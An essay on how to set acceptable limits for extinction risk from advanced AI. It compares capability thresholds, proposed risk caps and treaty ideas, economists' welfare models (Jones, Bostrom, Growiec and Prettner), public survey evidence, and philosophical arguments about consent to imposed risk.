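The capability thresholds that companies already use measure risk only indirectly, but testers can check a model's capabilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate its risk. Risk is hard to estimate partly because AI has little accident history to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers and society's weak points, so neither has all the information an estimate needs. Whoever produces the estimate may also want a low one, since a high one could block a profitable product.

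They therefore propose using risk thresholds mainly to determine which AI capabilities should trigger safeguards. A regulator or company would first choose an acceptable level of risk. Analysts would then trace how an AI system could cause the harm, and work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level unless particular safeguards were in place. If a direct estimate of the risk also exceeded the acceptable level, the company might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the project, but it would not automatically have to stop. As estimates improved, decisions could rely more directly on the risk threshold.

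Loosening the limit because risk estimates are unreliable is reasonable for a model that might help criminals steal money, but less reasonable when the risk is extinction. If analysts put the risk at 0.5% but admit that it could be 5%, a cautious regulator with a 1% limit might stop the project because of the uncertainty. If the system was in fact safe, people would lose years of benefits, but wrongly allowing a fatal system would kill everyone, and nobody could correct the mistake.

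Koessler and colleagues would also let a company depart from the limit by keeping a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability brings substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. A company racing its competitors will often conclude that one of these exceptions applies. A limit that only informs decisions can therefore restrain developers only if someone else decides when they may exceed it.

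### Proposals for AI, and one number

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work out thresholds for severe AI risks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody had yet published an authoritative and universally accepted set.

Most proposals would divide the job of setting the limit among several groups. Ziosi and colleagues cite Choi and Rogers (2025), who want input from the public. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend deliberation among many kinds of stakeholders, with generous safety margins. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues also wanted several parties to set thresholds together, and were mildly against leaving the job to governments alone, with an average score of −0.42.

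The surveyed experts gave less support to basing risk thresholds on people's preferences than to basing them on cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion or the limits in other industries. Among six groups that might advise on thresholds, the public got the least support, less even than AI companies. Experts have an obvious interest in favouring expertise, so this is weak evidence against giving the public authority. It does suggest that a panel of "stakeholders" could easily contain few ordinary people. The same project ran a public consultation with 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. Its organisers advertised it by email, on LinkedIn and on a policy website, which would not reach a cross-section of the public.

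*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, to cap the existential risk that each leading company may create. The project's example cap is 1% per month, and independent assessors would judge whether a company stays under it.

A company that ran at the cap of 1% a month for a year would create a risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. The cap applies to each company separately, so if five companies ran at it for a year and their risks were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) notes more generally that discussions of risk management tend to focus on single companies, while society accepts the risk from all of them together. A government that wanted to keep the total at 1% a month would have to divide that allowance among the companies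 and reduce each share whenever a new company joined.

Whether the cap is strict or lax depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, an unregulated rush through the most dangerous 18 months carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan reads as an irreversible loss of human control. That averages more than 7% a month, so the cap would remove most of the danger. But the cap would look lax to the forecasting panel whose members put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, because a single company could create more risk than that in six months without breaking the rule.

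No electorate or regulator chose the 1%. The proposal offers it as an example, and the independent assessors would only check whether companies comply. Someone who shares the project's forecast might defend the figure as the best achievable, because a much stricter cap could slow a careful country enough for a reckless rival to overtake it. That is a serious argument, but it shows only that the cap may be better than the alternatives, not that people would accept an 11% annual risk. Half of the SARA respondents refused a 1% risk, which one company could impose in a single month under the cap.

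Gan's model also shows why nobody can choose such a cap from public tolerance alone. In his scenario, without new safety research, the most advanced system would carry about 57 times the risk the cap allows. Bringing the risk under the cap would take at least 17 months if all computing power went to safety and the research was as productive as he assumes. The plan allows 30 months for all development, which is 18 months at full speed plus a 12-month delay before a rival catches up. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the cap and the 30-month limit. Whoever sets the limit would then have to choose between more risk and a longer delay, and they could not learn which the public preferred from a survey about maximum risk alone.

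### A national limit on a global risk

Safety rules usually cover a limited area. When US nuclear regulators assess the danger to society from a power plant, for example, they consider the population within 50 miles. Extinction would kill everyone, but an American poll or regulator represents about 4% of the world's population, and the SARA survey represents about 0.3%.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined who is entitled to a vote in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Voters cannot settle this by voting, because somebody must first decide who may take part in that vote. Including everyone the decision affects would be circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone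 in the world a vote on nearly everything. He accepts that this is impractical, and suggests that countries could instead limit what they may do to outsiders or compensate them for the harm.

Goodin's principle is much less startling when applied to extinction, because a decision to risk killing everyone obviously affects everyone. His fallback, compensation, also fails here because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. By his reasoning, a national majority has no better claim to accept this risk for the world than a company has to accept it for a nation.

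National decisions also have a practical flaw. If each country regulates only its own companies, the most tolerant country with capable developers in effect sets the limit for everyone. Suppose four countries allow no more than a 0.01% risk and a fifth allows 5%. Dangerous development will go ahead in the fifth country, and people in all five will face the 5% risk.

A proposal published by the Future of Life Institute would give other countries some power over the release of AI systems that are strong in two of three qualities: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Before a company released such a system, national authorities wherever people could use it would have to approve an estimate showing that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level. This would protect a country from harms that depend on local use, such as harm from a flawed medical system. But to train such a system,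 a developer would only have to register the training with its own government. If the system escaped control during training, or after release in a more permissive country, another country's refusal to approve it would not protect people there or anywhere else.

A treaty could do more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and recommends a conditional treaty. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, countries would pause AI when AI safety institutes determine that its risks have become unacceptable. This would stop the most tolerant country from deciding for everyone, if that country signed. But unless governments first agreed on what "unacceptable" means, the institutes, whose expertise is in testing AI systems, would have to judge what risk the world should accept. Governments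 might find it hard to agree, since people in a poor country may have more to gain from rapid growth and less influence over how companies share it.

### Experts estimate, the public values

An obvious compromise is for a representative group of citizens to say how much risk is worth taking for which benefits, for experts to estimate the risk, and for a regulator to compare the two. Cremer and Kemp recommend a similar division in research, between studying how extinction might happen and studying how bad it would be. Koessler and colleagues would have regulators define the limit but also call for a discussion about what risk "we, as a society" will accept.

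The division works well when the event is clearly defined and the experts roughly agree. If citizens set a limit of one in a million for a chemical leak and engineers estimate one in ten million, the factory can open. Neither condition holds for AI. Somebody must first choose whether to measure extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or existential risk, which is broader and can include a future without further technological progress. Otherwise, citizens could set a limit for one of these while experts estimate another. Citizens can avoid this by choosing the event themselves, as long as somebody explains the options in plain terms.

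Disagreement among experts causes more trouble. Suppose citizens choose a limit of 1%, and credible estimates of a project's risk range from 0.1% to 10%. A regulator who uses the middle of the range might allow the project, while one who wants to be confident that the risk is below the limit would stop it. Both apply the public's limit, but they disagree about how sure they must be. That is a judgement about values, though it looks like a technical detail. Citizens would also need to say how much doubt they would tolerate, and hardly any surveys include that question.

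Experts also influence how much risk the public will accept. If, as Fischhoff argued, people accept options rather than risks in isolation, they need to know what would happen if their country refused to build an AI system. An expert who tells them that a rival would build the same system a year later with fewer safeguards gives them a strong reason to accept more risk. That reason largely disappears if the expert says a treaty could hold the rival back. Experts disagree about what rivals would do as much as they disagree about the danger itself, so whoever briefs the citizens could change the limit substantially without telling them what to value.

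## The case for calculating the limit from welfare

Many economists would allow a risk as long as people's expected gain from it is larger than their expected loss, without asking citizens for a limit. A survey answer of 1% would not directly set the limit, because it is evidence of what people say and not of what would be good for them.

One attraction of calculating the limit from welfare is that the limit rises and falls with the benefits of AI, unlike a fixed limit. The calculation also includes what people would lose by forgoing advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, so a world that gives up advanced AI is not safe either.

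### When to switch the machine off

Most later work starts from Jones's growth model, published as a working paper in 2023 and in a journal in 2024. In the model, society can switch AI on for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. When society switches AI off, growth stops, but people keep their higher consumption for good. Growth of 10% is about five times the long-run American rate. Jones made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off.

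Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% in every future year, but carries a 1% chance of losing all those years. The gain and the loss can be compared by measuring both in consumption. Jones values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so a 1% chance of losing that year is as bad as losing about 6% of its consumption. Since the 10% gain is larger, the first year is worth the risk. The size of the population doesn't matter here, because each person shares equally in the gain and the loss.

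As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them, and staying alive to enjoy what they already have matters more. The value of a year of life therefore rises faster than consumption. Once it reaches ten times consumption, a 1% risk of extinction is as bad as losing 10% of consumption. That loss is as large as the benefit of the extra growth, so society should stop taking the risk.

In symbols, let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly extinction risk and *T* the number of years that the AI runs. Consumption *c* grows to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance of survival falls to e^(−*δT*). If *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing that a person gets from consuming *c*, society should choose *T* to make e^(−*δT*)*u*(*c*) as large as possible. The best stopping point is where

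*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* / *δ*

Here *u*′(*c*) is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. The left side, the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, starts at 6. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10.

The time it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Each time consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. With γ = 1, which economists call log utility, that value halves. The value of life is then 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, which means people are 55 times richer than today. That takes 40 years of growth, and by then the total risk of extinction has reached one in three.

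With γ = 2, the value of an extra dollar falls to a quarter each time consumption doubles. The value of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%. With γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2%.

The answer is just as sensitive to the risk itself. With log utility, doubling AI's yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none, because the first year's expected loss then equals 12% of consumption and its gain only 10%. The best policy becomes no AI at all once the yearly risk exceeds about 1.7%, and nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that level.

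The simple model also overstates the benefit of AI by assuming that the economy would not grow without it. Houlden (2024) summarizes and extends Jones's paper in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adding ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With this change, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, and AI is no longer worth running in another.

### Longer lives change the result

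Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a one-time risk. Society chooses once, either to adopt AI permanently and take that risk or never to adopt it and keep growing at 2% a year. Jones asks how high the risk can be before adoption stops being worthwhile.

| Curvature (γ) | Simple model: total risk at the best stopping point | Second model: highest one-time risk worth taking for 10% growth | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
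|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the second model) | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a fixed level, so infinite wealth would be only slightly better than very fast growth. Jones finds that even if AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the highest extinction risk worth taking would be 7.1% with γ = 2 and 2.6% with γ = 3.

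Longer lives, unlike extra consumption, do not lose their value as people get richer. In the last column of the table, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Jones also discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year, so the total discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. This makes the future worth a third more, which justifies accepting up to a one-in-four chance of losing it. Extra consumption accounts for the rest of each figure. Part of the gain from lower mortality comes from a larger future population, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die.

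Someone who thinks of AI as a way to get richer should therefore be much more cautious than someone who thinks of it as a way to cure cancer, even if they have the same values.

### What a 1% risk costs

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. At the usual value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, a country could justify spending about 5% of its output every year to eliminate it.

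Money probably cannot remove all of the risk. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% risk over ten years, and no amount of spending can eliminate more than half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Even under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

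This result shows a weakness in fixed limits. If a government took a 1% limit from a survey, AI would already meet it, and the government might spend nothing on safety. Jones calculates that the same government should spend almost a sixth of the country's output to reduce the risk by another third of a percentage point. But he would spend nothing if the starting risk were 0.1%, because the spending would reduce the risk too little. When he ran the model ten million times with varying assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

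### How much the answer depends on the value of life

Economists using the same kind of model can reach very different limits. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction that a government acting in everyone's interest should accept in exchange for much faster growth. With γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year, they get about 0.28%. With γ = 2 and growth of 10%, they get less than 0.001%, whereas Jones gets 4.9%.

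Most of this difference comes from the value of life. Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Growiec and Prettner choose theirs so that life has no value at a bare subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With γ = 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American. The amounts people actually pay for safety imply a far lower value. A government might still want to value humanity's survival much more highly than Jones does, but it would have to defend that choice directly.

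A welfare calculation therefore still requires the value judgement that the public would make in a survey. The economist makes part of it by choosing γ and the value of life. Growiec and Prettner themselves warn that people's preferences for spreading consumption over time may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about extinction risk for more than two decades, starts with a calculation that counts only years of life, not income. He takes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, and considers only people alive today.

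Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. Superintelligence might cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

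This holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to playing Russian roulette.

Bostrom also considers delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and waiting is then worthwhile only while the extinction risk falls by roughly two percentage points a year or more. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, the best choice under his formula would be to wait about eight months and launch at a risk of nearly 19%.

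That death rate is too high for the near future. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At this rate, about a third as many people would die during a delay, and in the same example it would be worth waiting several years. Bostrom's more detailed models also discount the future and value each extra year of life less than the one before. In these models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully.

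Bostrom has warned against reading 97% as an acceptable risk. He told critics that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed and whether extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. He also states in the paper that he isn't recommending any particular policy. He is right to give the warning, but the figure is easy to misread this way because the paper's table of these cutoffs is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

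In *Full speed ahead!*, a critical response to the paper, Häggström thinks that such disclaimers let Bostrom make a case for speed without taking responsibility for it. He also objects that the model counts people's wellbeing but mostly ignores what they want. He guesses that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A supporter of the calculation could reply that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström calls this paternalism and rejects it when everyone's life is at stake. He also criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

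The SARA survey only partly supports Häggström's guess, since half of the respondents did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for 20 more years of life and a solution to climate change.

### Putting a stated tolerance into the model

In slides from August 2025, Jones asks "What risk are you willing to take: 1%? 10%?" and answers with standard economic assumptions. An economist who wanted to respect the public's answer could instead try to build it into the calculation by working out what value of γ would make it rational.

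Suppose someone can accept a one-off risk of extinction to have ten times their present consumption for the rest of their life, or refuse and keep their present consumption. Let today's consumption be 1 and the wellbeing it provides, under Jones's function *u*, be 6. The highest risk worth taking, *p*, satisfies (1 − *p*) × *u*(10) = 6.

With log utility, *u*(10) is 8.30, and the break-even risk is about 28%. With γ = 2, *u*(10) is 6.90, and the break-even risk is 13%. With γ = 3, the break-even risk is 8%.

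To explain why someone would refuse even 1%, γ has to be much higher. When γ is above 1, wellbeing can never exceed 6 + 1/(γ − 1), however rich people become. For a very large gain, the break-even risk is therefore close to

1 / (1 + 6(γ − 1))

This equals 1% when γ is about 17.5, so someone who refuses a 1% risk must have a γ at least that high, if the model describes them correctly. Someone who refuses a 0.1% risk would need a γ of about 167, and no value of γ fits someone who refuses every risk, however small.

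A γ of 17.5 is hard to believe. Growiec and Prettner use values from 0.7 to 2, which they say comfortably cover the reasonable estimates. With γ = 17.5, doubling someone's consumption would divide the value of an extra dollar to them by about 185,000. The formula would also imply that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than 76% of the American average. On Jones's figures, that is about $30,000 a year, and most people in the world live on less. The problem is milder at ordinary values of γ, but it remains: the cutoff is about $5,700 a year with γ = 2 and $11,000 with γ = 3. Jones's function is therefore a poor guide to the interests of poor people even when γ is not fitted to a survey.

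The estimate also depends on what people expect to happen without AI, which the survey may not cover. The figure of 17.5 assumes that their incomes would not grow without it. In Jones's second model, where incomes grow at 2% a year without AI, a γ of about 4.5 is enough to make someone refuse a 1% risk, even for infinite wealth. The same survey answer can therefore imply either a very unusual attitude to money or a fairly cautious one.

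Even if the economist settled on 17.5, the model would set a limit below the public's 1%. In Jones's simple model, with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society would run the AI for less than four months and accept a total risk of about 0.3%. Someone who said they would accept 1% might not expect their answer to support a limit about three times as strict.

Fitting γ to SARA has a more basic problem. The survey offered longer lives, not higher incomes, and γ affects only the value of consumption. Whatever the value of γ, a person with 40 years left who is offered 20 more therefore breaks even at a one-in-three risk. In Jones's second model, halving the death rate would still justify a 25% risk of extinction with γ = 17.5.

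The economist could instead assume that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Bostrom uses a mild version of this, with a curvature of 0.26, which lowers the break-even risk for the 20 extra years from 33% to about 26%. Reducing it to 1% would take a curvature of about 0.975. But a person with that curvature would rather lose 20 of their remaining 40 years for certain than face a 2% risk of dying immediately, a choice hardly anyone would make.

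### Why people might refuse

Unusual preferences about money or life can't explain a gap as large as the one between one in three and 1%. Bostrom suggests that people's stated preferences may depart from their self-interest because they misunderstand their interests, care about others or future generations, hold different beliefs about AI, or give the answer they think sounds respectable.

Some respondents probably did misunderstand the probability. A person who hears "1% risk of catastrophe" may picture the catastrophe and mostly ignore the 1%. Their refusal would then be almost no evidence of how much they value extra consumption. If an economist used it to set γ at 17.5, the mistake would distort every other result of the model, and pay rises and economic growth would look nearly worthless to anyone on an average income.

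Economists who dismiss the public's answers about extinction risk as mistakes also have to explain why they trust the same public to value life. Their models take that value from people's choices and survey answers about small risks of death. The usual defence, that people have experience with ordinary dangers but none with extinction, is just as much a reason to doubt that a value based on ordinary dangers applies to extinction.

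Other respondents may have understood the offer and cared about something the model omits. They might see the end of humanity as a loss beyond their own death, because their family, country and culture would have no future. If their own remaining 40 years are worth 1, 60 years are worth 1.5, and *W* is the value they place on humanity continuing after them, the highest risk they should accept is 0.5 / (1.5 + *W*). This is 1% when *W* is about 49, so the refusal is rational for anyone who thinks the end of humanity would be about 49 times as bad as losing the rest of their own life. Many people might think so, whether or not they have children.

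The effect comes from concern for things that longer lives do not improve, such as whether there will be any more generations. Concern for living relatives would not have the same effect, because they would also get 20 more years.

An economist who fitted γ to these people's answers would mistake a strong attachment to humanity's survival for a lack of interest in money. If γ is 17.5, even perfectly safe growth is worth very little. But if people have an ordinary γ of 2 and place a high value on survival, safe growth is still worth as much as before, and a government should work hard to get the benefits of AI without the risk. With γ at 2, an economist could explain why people refuse a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for ten times the consumption by raising the value of a year of survival from 6 times yearly consumption to about 89 times.

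Some people may object to who is running the risk. Noetel reports that 32% of SARA respondents named distrust of AI companies as a reason people don't use AI. Someone might accept a 1% risk from a public body with strict safeguards but refuse it from a company racing its rivals. An estimate of that person's γ would then change if the project moved from one to the other, even though their attitude to money had not.

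Respondents may also think that nobody has the right to take such a gamble with other people's lives. In these models, a 1% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 1% of people for certain, because each person faces the same chance of death. Jones acknowledges that many people would not treat such cases alike. Most people would surely reject a plan to kill 80 million randomly chosen people so that everyone else could live 20 years longer, and they would reject it however long the survivors lived. Yet by the life-expectancy calculation, the plan is exactly as good as the offer in the survey. If someone refuses the AI risk for a similar reason, their refusal doesn't show how much benefit would make the risk acceptable to them. A γ of 17.5 would wrongly predict that they would accept the tenfold rise in consumption once the risk fell to 0.5%.

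Finally, people may not have believed the offer. Doubt about the benefit alone is unlikely to explain a refusal by someone who simply wants to live longer, because even a 3% chance of getting the 20 years would justify a 1% risk. It is more plausible that people doubted both the benefit and the stated risk. Suppose a respondent thinks AI has a one-in-four chance of delivering the extra years. That chance is worth five years on average, which makes the break-even risk 11%. If they also suspect that the true risk is 12%, the top of the range that Noetel quotes from forecasters, they should refuse.

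If people refused the offer because they distrusted it, their answer would reflect their beliefs about AI rather than their tolerance for risk. An economist who had recorded the refusal as high risk aversion (a high γ) could not explain the change if they later came to trust the offer and accepted.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations with Bostrom's comparison to surgery. They could offer one group the SARA bargain and another group an operation that has a 1% chance of killing them and otherwise gives them 20 more years. If most people accepted the operation, it would be hard to argue that people could not understand a 1% risk or did not want to live longer. Objections to the AI bargain would have to come from another difference between the offers, such as whether people believed the promise or who was put at risk, since the operation endangers only the person who agrees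 to it.

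## The case that risk needs consent

Some philosophers hold that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on people who have not agreed to it. They start from the thought that a patient can accept a 1% chance of dying in an operation for herself, but not for the next patient in the waiting room. Life-saving surgery and assault with a deadly weapon could involve the same cut and the same odds of death. MacLean (2012) argues in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* that consent is part of what separates them.

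Suppose Anna would accept a 1% risk of death in exchange for 20 more years of life, and her neighbour Ben would not. Anna may gamble with her own life, but not with Ben's. A million people like Anna have no right to gamble with his life either, because each of them can waive only their own claim against being put at risk. If this is correct, neither the public's average risk tolerance nor a majority's willingness can make an imposed extinction risk acceptable. A welfare calculation can't do so either, because Ben still hasn't agreed to the risk, even if his neighbours would gain a lot from it.

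Ben doesn't need a good reason to refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the rule in medicine lets a single non-expert veto some procedures, even if many expert physicians object.

### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two of the passenger's family members. The driver asks for permission, and any sane passenger refuses. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. The potential benefits were far greater than five minutes saved, but the release put eight billion lives at stake, nobody could calculate the odds, and Altman had asked almost none of the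 people at risk.

Häggström thinks some risks are acceptable. He would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, and he thinks crossing a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe. So the limit of acceptable risk must be somewhere above 10⁻³⁰. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction would kill 8,000 people on average, which he takes very seriously. But he distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and he declines to call the risk unacceptable on that basis alone.

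The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's stated tolerance for extinction risk from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He argues that other dangers also threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

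To someone who requires consent, Aaronson's 2% licenses other people to risk Aaronson's life and nobody else's.

Häggström does not go this far. He concedes that giving everyone a veto would have stopped the technological progress that made the world rich, and that the medical idea of informed consent is a poor fit for large engineering projects. He still thinks AI companies need democratic consent, which would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood it. But democratic consent would not satisfy Ben if he voted against the project and lost.

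Public complaints against AI companies often demand both democratic control and individual consent. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses the companies of "a form of tyranny" for building the technology without the people's consent. It also predicts that the public would end the whole project if it could vote, but it bases this on polls about AI at work and in daily life, not about extinction risk. A vote in favour of the project would meet the demand for democratic control but not the demand for individual consent.

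### Paying people for the risk

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, examines whether compensating people afterwards can respect their rights without their prior consent. His theory gives individuals strong rights over their bodies and property, and he asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. In the tradition he works in, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Since the theory sets no minimum size for certain harms, it gives no obvious cutoff for the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

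A society could ban the risky act, allow it if the actor compensates those it actually harms, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone who runs the risk. Compensating only the victims is cheapest, and it works for a dented car. Nozick recognises that death is the hardest case, because the victim cannot collect. He suggests promising a payment to the victim's estate and letting people sell their right to that payment while they are alive. A company that bought thousands of these rights would pay roughly what they were worth on average, so everyone at risk would receive some money in advance.

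This remedy cannot work for extinction, and neither can Goodin's idea of compensating outsiders, because nobody would buy a right to payment after the death of every human. Under a related principle in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair, and extinction could not be repaired at all.

The remaining option is to pay everyone beforehand. At the value of life Jones uses, compensation for a 1% risk would exceed a year of output per person. If people in other countries wanted the same amount in proportion to their incomes, the developer would owe more than the world produces in a year. It might instead pay in shares of future profits, which would cost nothing now and be valuable if all went well.

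A survey could help set the price by asking how much money people would want before accepting a given risk. Nozick distinguishes full compensation, which is just enough to leave a person glad that the thing happened, from market compensation, which is the price that person would have negotiated in advance. A survey might estimate an average for either. But paying everyone the average would underpay people who value their safety more than most, and people who would refuse any sum have no price to estimate.

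### A right not to be put at risk

Nozick left open whether people have a right against risk itself. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) uses the name "Risk Thesis" for the claim that they do, and she doubts it. If someone throws a log onto a highway, there is a tiny chance that a man now in Hong Kong will change his plans, fly in and trip over it. She would rather not say that the log-thrower has infringed a claim held by this man and by everyone else who could conceivably have tripped. Limiting the right to high risks would avoid this result, but Thomson asks how high a risk would have to be. She also points out that a fall might cause a bruise, a broken arm or death, so there is no single harm whose probability we could measure.

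These doubts are weaker when the risk is extinction. The harm is definite, and the people at risk are easy to identify because everyone would die, including the man in Hong Kong.

Thomson also shows that an act can be wrong without infringing a right. Suppose someone secretly plays Russian roulette on Smith, the gun doesn't fire, and Smith never finds out. Thomson thinks Smith has suffered no harm. The act was still wrong, because it imposed a high risk on him and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. If circumstances can justify a risk, one of them might be that most people badly want what the risk would bring, so survey evidence could be relevant.

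In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) defends the Risk Thesis by denying that rights are absolute. If your neighbour is away and you suddenly need some of her medicine to save your life, you may take it, though you infringe her right and owe her compensation. McCarthy borrows from Thomson the idea that an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. An ordinary drive imposes so small a burden that the driver's convenience can justify it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as taking an injured person to hospital. Except in cases such as self-defence, some risks are so great that no amount of good would justify them without consent.

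One of McCarthy's examples resembles the AI case. Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. Dumping it in a pond would give one neighbour a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, while pouring it into a river would give each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. A right against only high risks might protect the neighbour but nobody along the river, even though using the river would kill 100,000 times as many people on average. McCarthy tentatively answers that many people's small claims add up. By the same reasoning, a developer who imposes a one-in-a-million extinction risk faces small claims from eight billion people, for a total of 8,000 expected deaths.

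A risk's possible benefits also add up, however, and AI might benefit billions of people. McCarthy's theory therefore still requires much of the weighing that economists do, but gives more weight to those at risk.

Calling AI development "Russian roulette" also suggests that developers intend the danger. Many people think it is permissible to drive past Jones's house for pleasure when this gives him a one-in-a-million chance of death, but not to play Russian roulette on him with a million-chamber gun for equal pleasure. McCarthy suspects they are reacting to the fact that the roulette player intends the danger, while the driver only foresees it. AI developers are like the driver in this respect, so their defence has to rest on the size of the risk and the value of the benefits.

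McCarthy adds that whoever imposes a risk ought to seek the consent of those who bear it, even when the benefits justify the risk, though they need not always obtain it. The duty lapses when asking would be too burdensome, as it would be for a motorist who had to consult everyone along the road. An AI company can hardly use the same excuse, because it knows who bears the risk and a large international survey would cost very little compared with building the system. Such a survey could partly fulfil the duty, but the company would be seeking consent only from the people sampled, and the duty would mean little if the company were free to ignore the result.

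### Implied and hypothetical consent

In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) thinks actual consent is impossible to obtain for decisions that affect very many people. He still thinks consent is the most promising way to justify centralised decisions about risk, so he looks for other kinds of consent, including consent based on what a reasonable person would agree to. He warns that the more a model of consent can justify, the more controversial it is.

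Actual consent requires each person to agree. Even the half of SARA respondents who did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe never agreed to one. They answered a hypothetical question from researchers, and nobody told them that their answer would authorise a company to do anything.

People give implied consent through their conduct, as when someone accepts punches by joining a boxing match. It requires that they could have stayed out. Avoiding AI does not protect anyone from extinction, so using a chatbot cannot imply consent to that risk. A survey cannot establish implied consent either, because it depends on what people do rather than the opinions they report.

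Hypothetical consent is the agreement that people would give under suitable conditions, such as full information. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious patient. Manson calls it "notoriously problematic" as a basis for political authority. One problem, which Hansson (2004) identifies in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, is that reasonable people do not all follow the same rule for choosing under uncertainty. Someone who maximises life expectancy would readily take a 1% risk of extinction for 20 extra years of life, but someone who cares mostly about the worst outcomes would refuse. Choosing one of them as the standard for a reasonable person therefore settles in advance whether the risk has hypothetical consent.

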